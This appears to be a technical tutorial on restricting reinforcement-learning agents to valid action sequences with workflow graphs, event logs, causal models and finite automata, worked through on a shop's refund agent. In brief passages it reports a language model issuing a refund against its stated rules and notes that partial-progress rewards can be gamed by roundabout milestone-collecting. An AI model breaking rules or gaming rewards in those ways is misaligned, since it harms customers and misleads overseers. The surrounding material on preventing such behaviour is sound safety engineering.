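# Restricting reinforcement-learning exploration to valid action sequences with workflow graphs and causal models

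## Why an agent's choice of actions is restricted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a *state*, the information it has about its situation, and chooses an *action*. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then moves to a new state and returns a number called the *reward*. The agent is trained to maximize its total reward over time. One complete run through the task is an *episode*. The agent's *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Because the agent is not told which actions are correct, it has to find them by *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know.

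When a task takes many steps, nearly all sequences of actions are impossible, forbidden or useless, and people who know the task can often tell in advance which ones. Engineers can build that knowledge into the agent so that it explores only the sequences that a workflow, a set of rules or a causal model allows. The agent then tends to learn faster and break fewer rules while it learns, but it cannot learn any sequence that the engineers wrongly excluded.

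In an invented example, a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent has six actions: look up the customer's account, verify the customer's identity, check the order, refund, escalate to a human employee, and close the case. Each episode has five steps. In 98% of cases, the right path is look up, verify, check, refund, close. In the other 2%, the check reveals a problem the agent has no authority to settle, and the right path is look up, verify, check, escalate, close. An episode succeeds and earns a reward of 1 if the agent follows the right path exactly; otherwise it fails and earns 0. Real service policies have similar rules. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test suite for customer-service agents, requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start, and to transfer the user to a human "if and only if" the request lies beyond the agent's own actions.

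### Sparse reward and random trial

The refund agent's reward is *sparse*, meaning it comes only at the end, and only for a tiny share of the possible sequences. An agent that picks at random among six actions, five times in a row, can produce $6^5 = 7{,}776$ sequences. Only one is right for the case at hand, so the agent will succeed about once in 7,776 tries. An attempt that goes wrong at the last step gets the same zero reward as one that goes wrong at the first, so the agent learns nothing from near misses.

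*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the "combination lock", the standard example of this problem, to show why long tasks differ in kind from single choices. When each episode is a single choice, some random exploration is inefficient but still works. In the lock, the agent gets a reward only after choosing the one good action at each of $H$ steps, and an agent that explores at random needs a number of episodes that grows at least as fast as $2^H$.

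The odds are far worse in ordinary software than in the refund example. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) trained agents to fill in an airline's flight-search form. The page had over 200 elements, and a typical episode needed at least 11 actions. They estimated that a random agent's chance of earning any positive reward was below $10^{-20}$, even though they gave partial credit for a complete form with some fields wrong.

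Today's language-model agents do not start by choosing uniformly at random, and they often succeed at once on short tasks, but success becomes rare again on long ones. A common training method samples a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the update is zero. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, found that every attempt failed in most groups early in training. The untrained policy put most of its probability on actions that changed little, so a language model can begin with worse odds than a random agent on the steps that matter. The paper also proves that if a fixed policy takes the right step with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, and the trainer samples groups of $K$ attempts,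 the expected number of groups up to the first success is at least $\varepsilon^{-H}/K$. For a refund agent that chooses at random, in groups of eight, this bound is 972 groups, and all but the last leave the policy unchanged.

*When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) treats exploration as the central problem on hard tasks. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) needed over 12 million samples to observe a single success on a simulated long task.

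Restricting the agent's choice of actions is one of several remedies. Fu and colleagues reward partial progress, measured by how many intermediate results of a reference solution an attempt has reached. Because this can teach the agent to collect milestones by a roundabout route, they count every milestone as reached once the agent reaches the goal. When every attempt in a group fails, Yang and colleagues give credit to those that reached new observations. But when they resumed failed attempts from where each had stopped, the ones that had seen more did only slightly better, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) defends the simplest remedy, leaving the reward unchanged and sampling more attempts per task, with a group size chosen from a pilot estimate of the success rate. This works when the starting policy occasionally succeeds, but a refund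 agent acting at random would need a group of about 17,900 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success.

These remedies do not keep the agent from causing harm while it searches. Of the 7,776 sequences open to the refund agent, 3,376 contain a refund before any verification. With real customers, unlike in a simulator, such a refund costs money, and the agent learns from a penalty only after the money has gone. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* about systems that deal with people, where exploration may harm users, burden them or drive them away. The case for a restriction is therefore stronger where violations do harm than where slow learning is the only problem.

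### Valid actions and good actions

A *valid action* is one whose preconditions hold and which the rules permit in the current state. It need not be a good action. As Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) write in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, "Validity is distinct from optimality." In the games they study, an agent can descend only when it stands on a staircase. A designer can determine this from the state without any learning, but the agent must learn whether descending is wise at that moment. Similarly, the refund agent can validly close the case straight after the lookup, but this leaves the customer without a refund.

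The restriction removes invalid actions, and the agent learns to choose among the rest. If a designer also removes actions that merely look bad, they make some of those choices for the agent, which cannot correct any mistakes because it can never try the removed actions.

Zabounidis and colleagues also argue that an invalid action is always worse than some valid alternative, which would mean that removing it never reduces reward. This seems right for impossible actions, since trying to open a door that isn't there achieves nothing. It is less clear for actions that are possible but forbidden. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, analyse a telecom company's service policy under which the agent must confirm that a bill is overdue before it requests payment. The company's software does not check this itself, so a forbidden request would still go through. If the reward measured only how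 many bills customers paid, breaking the rule might raise it. In this case the restriction can reduce reward, and the designer accepts that because the rule matters for other reasons.

A *rare but necessary action* is valid or needed in only a few situations, but the agent cannot handle those situations without it. Examples are descending stairs and the escalate action.

### Rules about one action and rules about a sequence

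*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses two retail rules that constrain an agent in different ways. One requires a refund to go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. A program can check this when the agent proposes the refund, by comparing the proposed destination with the order record. The check is useful because, in one of the paper's trials, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to refund a credit card purchase to a PayPal account, although its instructions contained the rule.

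Under the other rule, the agent must confirm who the customer is before it opens an order. The request to open the order looks the same whether or not the agent has done this, so only the history of its earlier actions can show whether the request is permitted.

A detailed model of order is much more useful for some tasks than for others. Kang and colleagues sorted 121 requirements from three service policies by hand. They separated requirements that a program can check from the proposed action alone, those that need evidence from earlier in the conversation but in no particular order, and those that set the order of steps. The last kind made up 2 of 43 requirements for an airline, 1 of 28 for a retailer and 27 of 50 for a telecom company. Even "verify first" can usually be enforced by checking, just before the agent acts, that verification has happened. That is not enough for the telecom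 company's overdue-bill procedure, in which the agent must send a payment request, tell the customer to look for it, take the payment only after the customer accepts, and then confirm that the bill shows as paid before reporting success. A check at the moment of payment cannot enforce the confirmation that must follow.

Kang and colleagues call a partial sequence valid if it can be continued into a complete sequence that follows the policy. Once a sequence becomes invalid, therefore, no later action can repair it. A restriction on order has to prevent the first wrong step, because a check at the end can only detect the violation.

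### Workflow graphs and causal graphs

A *workflow graph* is a graph of the stages of a task in which each edge is a step allowed at that stage. The agent's current position in the graph, the *workflow state*, summarises what the agent has done so far. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the workflow for forwarding an email is to click an email title, click "Forward", type an address into a textbox, and click "Send". This workflow narrows the agent's choice at each step, but the agent still chooses which email to click and which address to type.

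Researchers in process mining, who reconstruct business procedures from event records, use a similar graph called the directly-follows graph. *LLMs that Understand Processes* (2025) defines it as capturing which activities can, or "have been observed to", directly follow each other. These are two different graphs, because a step that is allowed but rare may be missing from the records, and a graph built from them will then exclude it.

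A *causal graph* uses arrows to show which variables directly influence which others. Its main use is to predict the result of an *intervention*, which means setting a variable to a chosen value instead of letting its usual causes determine it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a clinic example in which watching and intervening lead to opposite conclusions. Physicians give treatment A to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment B to everyone else, and younger patients recover more easily whichever treatment they get. With one choice of numbers in the model, none of the patients on A recover and 25% of those on B do. But 40% would recover if the clinic gave everyone A, and only 20% if it gave everyone B. Because age influences both treatment and recovery, an agent that only watched the physicians would choose B, the worse treatment.

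A workflow graph can rule out a step that would work, such as a refund to an unverified customer, while a causal graph can show that a permitted step is pointless to try because it has no influence on the outcome.

### What a graph does to the odds

Suppose the shop draws a workflow graph for its refund agent. Every episode starts with *look up*. After *look up* the agent may *verify* or *close*, and after *verify* it may *check* or *close*. After *check* it may *refund*, *escalate* or *close*. After *refund* or *escalate* it may only *close*. An agent that chooses at random among the allowed actions now follows the right path with probability $1 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 \times 1 = \tfrac1{12}$. The group of 17,900 attempts shrinks to 27, and no sequence in the graph contains a refund without verification. The agent must still learn not to close a case too early and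 to tell cases that need a refund from those that need a human, because the graph allows both mistakes.

Suppose the person who drew the graph had never seen an escalation and left that edge out. Only two actions then remain after "check", and an agent choosing at random finds the refund path once in 8 tries on average.

| Restriction | Refund path, in a refund case | Escalation path, in an escalation case | Average wait for the first escalation success |
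|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 1 in 7,776 | 1 in 7,776 | 388,800 episodes |
| Full graph | 1 in 12 | 1 in 12 | 600 episodes |
| Graph without the escalate edge | 1 in 8 | never | never |

Only one episode in 50 is an escalation case, so the waits in the last column are 50 times 7,776 and 50 times 12. All these figures assume that the agent keeps choosing at random and has not begun to learn.

The smaller graph does better on the measures a developer would probably watch first. On 98% of cases, it produces early successes 1.5 times as often as the full graph, and an agent trained with it can reach an overall success rate of 98%. The failures in the other 2% are visible, but the agent never escalates, so its experience can't show that escalating would have worked. More training does not change this. The unrestricted agent would eventually learn to escalate in those cases, but far too slowly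 to be practical.

The builder of such an agent has to make several choices, and their order matters. The first is the source of the structure, which can be recorded demonstrations and logs, written rules, a known causal graph, or the agent's own experience. The next is how to make the learning algorithm respect that structure, for instance through an action mask, which gives disallowed actions probability zero. The builder then chooses the *constraint strength*, meaning how much of the space of action sequences the restriction removes and whether the agent can ever violate it; a soft restriction discourages an action without forbidding it. The builder must also secure *coverage*, the extent to which training reaches the states and actions that the finished agent will need, and the escalation cases show how a restriction can destroy it. Finally, if the agent is a language model, the builder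 has to decide which of its messages and tool calls count as steps in the workflow.

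## Taking workflows from demonstrations and logs

The person who drew the refund graph already knew the procedure. Often nobody has written a procedure down, but people carry it out every day, and a builder can record them. A raw recording is too specific to serve as a restriction. For example, if a person clicks on Bob's name to forward Bob's message, the rule could be "click on Bob", "click on the sender named in the request" or "click on any message". Liu and colleagues' method, *workflow-guided exploration*, lets the agent learn which rule to follow by trial and error.

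### Turning a demonstration into a set of workflows

A *demonstration* records a person completing the task as a sequence of web pages and the person's action on each. For every action, the algorithm lists all the descriptions in a small fixed language that fit the action. Liu and colleagues call each description a workflow step. It is a function $z$ that maps the current page $s$ to a set of actions $z(s)$. For example, `Click(Tag("img"))` returns a click on each image on the page. The language can describe elements by their HTML tag, their text, or their position (within 30 pixels of another element, or in the same row or column as one). It can also refer to a field of the goal, such as the recipient, instead of a fixed word.

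Choosing one description from each step's list gives one workflow, so a demonstration of $T$ steps yields $|Z_1| \times \cdots \times |Z_T|$ workflows, where $Z_t$ is the list for step $t$. The algorithm stores them as a *lattice*, a layered graph in which every path from the first layer to the last is a workflow. People make stray clicks while recording, so the lattice also contains shortcuts that skip a step or merge two consecutive typing actions.

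Most of these workflows are useless, because their descriptions are too narrow or too broad. A simple *workflow policy* learns which to use. Given a goal $g$, it samples a demonstration $d$, then at each step a description $z_t$, then an action $a_t$:

$$d \sim p(d \mid g) \propto \exp[\mathrm{sim}(g, g_d)]$$

$$z_t \sim \pi_w(z \mid d, t) \propto \exp(\psi_{z,t,d})$$

$$a_t \sim p(a \mid z_t, s_t) = \frac{1}{|z_t(s_t)|}$$

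The similarity $\mathrm{sim}(g, g_d)$ is 1 if the two goals have the same fields and $-\infty$ otherwise, so the policy is equally likely to pick any demonstration of the same kind of request. Each $\psi_{z,t,d}$ is a single learned number. The last formula gives equal probability to every action that fits the chosen description.

The second formula does not include the page $s_t$, so the choice of description depends only on the demonstration and the step number. Liu and colleagues call this environment-blindness. The policy therefore has few parameters and improves quickly, but it cannot adapt its plan to what is on the page.

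### Forwarding an email

Suppose the demonstrator forwarded Bob's message to Alice, and the agent must now forward Carol's message to Dan. The numbers here are invented. Each page has 20 elements, and the goal has three values that the agent could type into any of them ("forward", "Carol" and "Dan"), which makes 80 possible actions per page. The lattice offers these descriptions:

| Step | Description | Actions that fit | Is the right action among them? |
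|---|---|---|---|
| Open the message | `Click(Text("Bob"))` | 1 | no |
| | `Click(Tag("div"))` | 10 | yes |
| | `Click(Text(Field("from")))` | 1 | yes |
| Press "Forward" | `Click(Text("Forward"))` | 1 | yes |
| | `Click(Tag("span"))` | 5 | yes |
| Enter the recipient | `Type(Tag("input"), "Alice")` | 1 | no |
| | `Type(Tag("input"), Field(*))` | 3 | yes |
| | `Type(Tag("input"), Field("to"))` | 1 | yes |
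| Press "Send" | `Click(Text("Send"))` | 1 | yes |
| | `Click(Tag("span"))` | 5 | yes |

Before the agent has learned anything, all descriptions of a step are equally likely, so it opens the right message with probability $\tfrac13(0 + \tfrac1{10} + 1) \approx 0.37$. The other three steps succeed with probabilities 0.60, 0.44 and 0.60, and the whole episode succeeds about once in 17 tries. An agent choosing uniformly at random among all 80 actions at each step would succeed about once in 41 million tries.

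After a success, the algorithm adjusts each $\psi$ to make the actions it took more likely. The broad description `Click(Tag("div"))` produces the click on Carol's name with probability 1/10, while the description that refers to the sender field produces it with probability 1. The algorithm therefore attributes 1/11 of the click to the broad description and 10/11 to the sender field. All three descriptions started with a probability of 1/3, and each update is proportional to the description's share of the click minus 1/3, which is +0.58 for the sender field, −0.24 for the broad description and −0.33 for "Bob". A single success thus favours the most precise description that still works on a new request.

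### A restriction on exploration only

The algorithm saves all successful episodes in a *replay buffer* and uses them to train a second policy, a neural network that reads the whole page and becomes the finished agent. The network also runs its own episodes, and the algorithm adds the successful ones to the buffer. The workflow policy is used only to find successful episodes.

The lattice does not limit the network, which may choose any action on the page. The network can therefore handle cases that no workflow describes, and a missing description does less damage than the missing edge in the refund graph. This freedom also means that the method does not guarantee how the network will behave. If every demonstrator verified the customer before paying, the workflow policy would mostly do so too, but the network could still try a refund first in one of its own episodes. Workflow-guided exploration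 addresses slow learning, but preventing harm requires restricting the network as well.

The usual way to use demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which trains the network to copy the demonstrator's action on each recorded page. With ten recordings, a large network can memorise details that happen to recur in them. Liu and colleagues' method trains the network on the agent's own successes, which come from many different pages and requests, and never on the demonstrations.

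### What the method achieved in 2018

The previous best system on these small web tasks, which Shi and colleagues built in 2017, used about 200 demonstrations per task. Liu and colleagues used 3 to 10 and did better on all but two of the 40 tasks in their main comparison. That comparison changes both the training method and the input, because the older system worked mainly from pixels and theirs read the page's HTML. A cleaner test keeps their network and number of demonstrations but replaces workflow-guided exploration with behavioural cloning followed by reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates, in per cent, on some of the harder tasks.

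| Task | Steps | Cloning, then reinforcement learning | Workflow policy alone | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick 5–12 named checkboxes | 13 | 0 | 43 | 84 |
| Fill in a form whose fields change order | 4 | 5 | 78 | 100 |
| Fill in a form whose layout changes | 4 | 99 | 9 | 100 |
| Handle email from a request in plain English | 4 | 28 | 0 | 93 |
| Act on a stated number of matching posts | 12 | 2 | 3 | 42 |
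| Act on all matching posts ("social-media-all") | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Across the 11 tasks compared, the full method's success rate was 42 percentage points higher on average. On several of the hardest tasks, workflows with ten demonstrations also worked better than cloning with 1,000.

The cloned agents failed in two typical ways. They pressed "Submit" before ticking all the boxes, probably because every demonstration includes that click while the boxes vary. They also got stuck in loops, ticking and unticking the same box.

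The workflow policy alone did badly on changing layouts because its choices don't depend on the page. On another checkbox task, where the request used synonyms of the labels, the workflow language could not describe "a word that means the same", and the workflow policy reached 34%. The full method reached 94%, because the network needs only occasional successes to learn from. This is presumably also how the email agent went from 0% to 93%, since a success rate that rounds to zero still yields some successes over a long training run.

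The method failed completely on "social-media-all". A likely reason is that only the page shows how many posts match, so a policy that ignores the page can't determine how many steps to take. When the request included the number, success rose to 42%. If the restricted explorer almost never succeeds, the buffer stays empty and the network has to search on its own again.

On the airline's flight-search form described earlier, the average reward on round-trip searches was 0.97 with one demonstration, compared with 0.57 for the older system with about 80 demonstrations. On a harder version that added passenger numbers and seat class, the average was 0.86 with ten demonstrations.

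### How web agents are trained now

These results date from when web agents began training with no information about what a button was. Current agents start from a model pretrained on large amounts of text and images. Developers usually train it to imitate demonstrations directly, a step that Liu and colleagues avoided, and then apply reinforcement learning. Researchers still use MiniWoB++, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues released, but *LifeMem* (2026) treats it as the simpler of its two web environments.

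In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) first trained an agent to imitate only 412 successful attempts, all produced by a larger model, whereas a competing open agent had imitated 278,000 attempts. They kept the set small because they thought too much imitation would limit what the agent could learn afterwards. They then trained it on about 2,200 tasks on live websites. The agent has 13 general browser tools and no workflow, and it succeeded on 67.0% of tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark on real websites. Their approach is close to the 2018 argument for workflows, which was that demonstrations should make early success possible and the agent should learn the rest from its own experience.

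Scoring has also changed since the small tasks of 2018, which came with an exact test of success. Open-ended requests on live websites usually have no such test, so Yang, Wu and colleagues had another model judge each attempt. Developers still use a script where one can check the result. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which trains agents for desktop and web software, scores attempts with scripts during reinforcement learning. Its largest model outperformed two larger ones, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3, on WebArena-Verified, a set of multi-step website tasks.

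NorthCUA still uses intermediate steps when ordinary attempts at a task keep failing. A planning agent reads the request and the script that checks the result, then divides the task into milestones, each with its own check. When an attempt passes a check, the system saves a snapshot of the software and the agent's notes, and later attempts start from there. In a task that involved modeling a greenhouse café in 3D, several attempts could work on the final rendering without rebuilding the frame. The milestones change where an attempt begins but don't restrict the agent's actions, and the original script still has to accept the finished result. This works only where the software can return to a saved state, so it would not help with a refund that has already reached a customer.

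### Searching for the best order of milestones

A demonstration shows one order of steps that works, but it may not be the best one. Five milestones can be ordered in 120 ways, and training an agent from scratch for each would take a lot of compute. *Workflow Search Reinforcement Learning over Structured Decompositions* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of order as a search problem. An outer loop picks a workflow, here an ordered set of milestones. An inner loop then trains a policy that takes the workflow as input, using a shaped reward, which adds extra signals to guide learning. The outer loop uses the policy's return to score the workflow.

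The outer loop predicts returns with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives every option a predicted value and an uncertainty, and assumes that similar options have similar values. One trial therefore carries information about many untried orders. The next choice follows the *upper confidence bound* rule, which Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) analysed for Gaussian processes in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*:

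$$w_t = \arg\max_w \; \mu_{t-1}(w) + \beta_t^{1/2}\,\sigma_{t-1}(w)$$

Here $\mu_{t-1}(w)$ is the predicted return of workflow $w$ after $t-1$ trials, $\sigma_{t-1}(w)$ is the standard deviation that measures the prediction's uncertainty, and $\beta_t$ sets the weight of this uncertainty in the search.

An invented example has three orders of the same milestones. Order B swaps two neighbouring milestones of order A, and their returns have a correlation of 0.8 in the model. Order C is very different from A, and the correlation between their returns is 0.1. All predictions start at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in a trial has variance 0.1. One trial of A returns 1. For an order with correlation $k$ to A, the new prediction is $k/1.1$ and the new variance is $1 - k^2/1.1$.

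| Order | Prediction | Uncertainty | Score with $\beta^{1/2} = 1$ | Score with $\beta^{1/2} = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.30 | 1.21 | 1.51 |
| B | 0.73 | 0.65 | **1.37** | 2.02 |
| C | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | **2.08** |

With the smaller weight the search stays near the order that worked, and with the larger one it tries something unfamiliar.

### The two sources of error

*Regret* is the reward lost by not having made the best choice from the start. Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on it that separates errors in choosing workflows from errors in training under them. The idea can be written in one line. Let $J^*(w)$ be the best return any policy can achieve under workflow $w$, let $w^*$ be the best workflow, and let $J(w_t, \pi_t)$ be what the trained policy achieved in round $t$. Then

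$$J^*(w^*) - J(w_t, \pi_t) = \underbrace{J^*(w^*) - J^*(w_t)}_{\text{search error}} + \underbrace{J^*(w_t) - J(w_t, \pi_t)}_{\text{training error}}$$

The standard bound on the search error comes from Srinivas and colleagues. If the model's assumptions hold and there are $|D|$ options, the total regret after $T$ rounds is, with high probability, at most of order $\sqrt{T\,\gamma_T \log|D|}$, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. The number of options enters only through its logarithm. Going from five milestones to ten raises the number of orders from 120 to 3,628,800, but only about triples $\log|D|$.

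The quantity $\gamma_T$ is the most information that $T$ trials could give about the returns of all options. It grows slowly when a few features of an order determine its return, because a few trials then remove most of the uncertainty. If the returns of different orders were unrelated, $\gamma_T$ would grow in proportion to $T$ until the search had tried every order, and the bound would give no useful guarantee before then. The method therefore depends on describing workflows so that those with similar descriptions have similar returns.

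If the inner learner falls short by 0.1 in every round, this training error adds $0.1\,T$ to the total regret, however well the outer loop chooses. Training error can also mislead the search, because a good order that takes long to learn looks bad after a short training run, and the Gaussian process then lowers its prediction for similar orders too. Longer training on each candidate reduces this risk but leaves time for fewer candidates.

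Jiang and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld, a simple board on which the agent must visit places in a certain order, and in CAGE Challenge 2, a simulation of defending a company network. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes a network of 13 machines in three zones and a defender with 145 actions, such as analysing a machine, restoring it or setting up a decoy. The attacker must break into several machines to get from the users' zone to the operational target. According to *Ask the Expert* (2026), the defender sees only alerts and session data, and an episode lasts 100 steps. With 145 actions at each step, there are about $10^{216}$ possible action sequences.

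Workflow search learned significantly faster than the baselines, which included two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms without workflows and a hierarchical method. Its returns were "higher or comparable", so the clearer gain is in speed. The advantage was largest when the description of workflows captured a simple underlying structure, which is consistent with the bound. A causal model can also shrink this search. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 Using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) used one for the same network.

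Unlike a fixed graph, the search can recover from a bad first guess about order. It is still limited to the workflows on its list, and someone has to supply the milestones.

### Turning event logs into a graph

Many organisations have records of thousands of completed cases. An *event log* lists each event with its case, the activity and the time. *Process discovery* builds a process model from such a log. The simplest version produces the directly-follows graph introduced earlier and labels each edge with how often the second activity directly follows the first in the log. In 1,000 typical refund cases, the edge from "check" to "refund" would have a count of 980 and the edge from "check" to "escalate" a count of 20.

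Such a graph can permit sequences that never happened. Suppose some employees verify the customer and then check the order, while others check first and verify afterwards. Both groups verify before they refund:

- look up, verify, check, refund, close
- look up, check, verify, refund, close

The combined graph has an edge from "look up" to "check", from the second group, and an edge from "check" to "refund", from the first. An agent can follow these two edges and refund a customer whom nobody has verified. Every edge is genuine, but a position that records only the latest activity doesn't show whether verification has happened, so the workflow state has to record that separately.

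Logs of skilled work are often free text, but classical process-mining tools need structured records. *GraphMind* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph from notes that Microsoft engineers wrote while fixing failures in cloud databases. A language model extracts the problems and actions in each incident and the links between them, such as "this action leads to that one" or "this action resolves that problem". The system then removes details such as timestamps and machine addresses, groups entries that mean nearly the same thing, and replaces each group with one node that inherits all its members' links. When new incidents arrive, it undoes the grouping, adds the new entries and groups everything again. The graph also has links labelled "causes", but these record what engineers believed about an incident rather than causal relations tested by intervention.

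Experts annotated 30 incidents by hand to check the extraction. The system found 93% of the "leads to" links that the experts had marked, and 90% of the links it produced were correct. This is good enough for suggestions, but if the graph were used as a strict restriction, it would allow some wrong steps and block some right ones. Actions that the notes implied but did not state caused 38% of the errors, more than any other source. Grouping can add errors like those in the refund example, because a merged node joins the beginning of one incident to the end of another.

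The finished graph covered 1,330 incidents and had 13,344 nodes. Extraction cost $0.22 per incident, or roughly $290 in total. Zhu and colleagues compared an agent that used the graph with one that retrieved summaries of past incidents. On 93 new incidents, the share of conclusions unsupported by the evidence was 3.8% with the graph and 22.7% with the summaries.

The agent treats this graph as advice. A language model chooses among the actions near its current position in the graph, and can move elsewhere in the graph if none of them seems useful. When a successful investigation goes from one node to another with no link between them, the system adds the link. It added 289 links in six rounds of 15 investigations. The graph still had gaps in a 12-week trial with engineers, where 45% of the failures involved new services or rare faults that it did not yet cover, although there were fewer than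 20 failures in all.

### Choosing between demonstrations, logs and experts

Demonstrations suit tasks that have no useful log or whose difficulty lies in fine details, such as which box to click. Giving them requires no programming skill, and in 2018 ten were often enough. But ten refund cases picked at random would have an 82% chance of containing no escalation, so the builder should choose the cases deliberately and ask someone to demonstrate an escalation.

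Logs are better than demonstrations when a procedure has many branches and no single person knows them all. They also show how common each branch is. However, they include employees' mistakes and shortcuts. Deleting edges with low counts can remove some of these mistakes, but it can also remove necessary actions that are rarely taken. Some necessary branches may also be missing from the log.

Experts are expensive, and Zhu and colleagues found hand-written guides hard to maintain and unable to cover the many unusual cases. For a large procedure, it makes sense to draft the graph from logs and have experts review the rare edges, which are few enough to read one by one. Experts are still needed where a wrong step does harm, because recordings of permitted behaviour do not show what is forbidden. If every employee in the log verifies the customer before checking the customer's order, that may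 be a rule or a habit. Someone who knows the policy, or a written manual, can clarify that the two steps may happen in either sequence but must both come before the refund.

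## Turning rules about order into a state machine

A program that enforces rules about order has to record some of what the agent has already done, but not the whole history. For the rule "no refund before verification", it only needs to record whether verification has happened.

A *finite automaton* is a simple machine for recording such facts. It has a fixed set of states, a starting state, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state for every combination of current state and action. Its states serve as the workflow states. The automaton for this rule has three:

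| Workflow state | After *verify* | After *refund* | After any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified (start) | Verified | Violation | Unverified |
| Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

No action leads out of the violation state, so the program enforces the rule by blocking every action that leads into it. Here, it blocks *refund* while the workflow state is "unverified".

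Automata can also count up to a limit. The rule "at most three attempts to verify" needs one state for each count from zero to three, plus the violation state. No finite automaton can enforce "never issue more refunds than returns received" if the numbers have no limit, because it would need a state for every possible difference between returns and refunds.

### Combining the automaton with the environment

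Suppose the shop's software shows the agent one of four pages: the queue, the customer's account, the order, or a closed case. *Look up* opens the account page, *check* opens the order page, and *close* ends the case. The agent can verify or refund from the account page or the order page, and neither action changes the page. The shop has three rules: no refund before verification, no refund before a check, and no second refund. The example leaves out escalations for simplicity.

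The right action on the order page depends on what happened earlier. An agent that has checked the order but not verified the customer should verify. If it has done both, it should refund, and if it has already refunded, it should close the case. A policy that receives only the page must use the same probabilities in all three situations. The best it can do is choose at random between *verify* and *check* on the account page, and between *refund* and *close* on the order page. Even with more training, it completes an ordinary refund in five correct steps only once in 16 tries.

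The remedy is to give the learner the pair $(s, q)$, where $s$ is the environment state and $q$ the workflow state. When the agent takes action $a$, both parts change together:

$$(s, q) \xrightarrow{\;a\;} (s', \delta(q, a))$$

The environment moves from $s$ to $s'$ with its usual probability, and the automaton moves from $q$ to $\delta(q,a)$. Together they form a combined system called the *product*. Its next state depends only on the current pair $(s,q)$ and the action. Standard learning algorithms assume this, so they work on the product without modification.

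Each of the three rules adds one yes-or-no fact, so there are $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ workflow states without a violation and $4 \times 8 = 32$ pairs. Only 14 of these can occur:

| Page | Workflow states that can occur | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | nothing done | 1 |
| Account | nothing done; verified; checked; both; refunded | 5 |
| Order | checked; both; refunded | 3 |
| Closed | the same five as for the account page | 5 |

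The rules allow a refund only after both earlier steps, and the order page appears only after a check, so some pairs can never occur. Leaving these out matters because the number of workflow states doubles with every independent fact, and twenty facts would give more than a million states. A builder should therefore record only facts that some rule uses, and generate only the pairs that the agent can reach.

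### Three operators for writing rules

Drawing automata by hand is slow and error-prone. Engineers can instead write rules in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". Software can then translate the formulas into automata. Three operators can express most of the rules in a refund policy.

- **Always**, written $\mathbf{G}$: $\mathbf{G}(\text{refund} \to \text{approved destination})$ means that every refund goes to an approved destination.
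- **Weak until**, written $\mathbf{W}$: $\neg\text{refund}\;\mathbf{W}\;\text{verify}$ means that no refund happens until the agent has verified the customer. A case with neither step also satisfies the rule. The ordinary "until" operator, $\mathbf{U}$, would require a verification in every case, even when the customer only wants to know the opening hours.
- **Eventually**, written $\mathbf{F}$: $\mathbf{F}\,\text{close}$ means that the agent closes the case at some point.

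The operators can also be combined. The telecom company's requirement that the agent confirm a bill's status after taking payment becomes $\mathbf{G}(\text{pay} \to \mathbf{F}\,\text{confirm})$.

The first two example rules are *safety* rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines these as rules for which every forbidden sequence has a beginning that no continuation can repair. A program can enforce such a rule by blocking the step that would complete the bad beginning. No single step breaks an "eventually" rule, because an open case could still be closed on the next step. A program that only blocks actions can't make the agent finish, but it can ensure that a permitted way to finish always remains.

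### Removing dead ends

An action can break no rule and still leave the agent with no permitted way to finish. Suppose the agent verifies customers by asking for a code sent to their phone, and each customer gets one attempt. Once the agent has promised a refund, it also may not close the case without paying. If the agent promises a refund first and the customer then enters the wrong code, the agent can neither pay the refund nor close the case.

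An algorithm can find such actions by starting from the dead ends and working backwards:

1. Let $K$ be the set of all product states that break no rule, and mark the acceptable endings.
2. Remove from $K$ every state in which an event outside the agent's control, such as a customer's reply, could lead out of $K$.
3. Remove from $K$ every state from which no path inside $K$ reaches an acceptable ending.
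4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither removes anything.
5. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that lead to a state in $K$.

The procedure must stop, because $K$ is finite and only shrinks. The promise example has nine states and one ending:

| State | Possible next steps |
|---|---|
| A. New case | request code → B; promise → C |
| B. Waiting for code | right code → D; wrong code → E |
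| C. Promised, unverified | request code → F |
| D. Verified | promise → G; refund → H |
| E. Code failed | close → end |
| F. Promised, waiting for code | right code → G; wrong code → I |
| G. Promised, verified | refund → H |
| H. Refunded | close → end |
| I. Promised, code failed | none |

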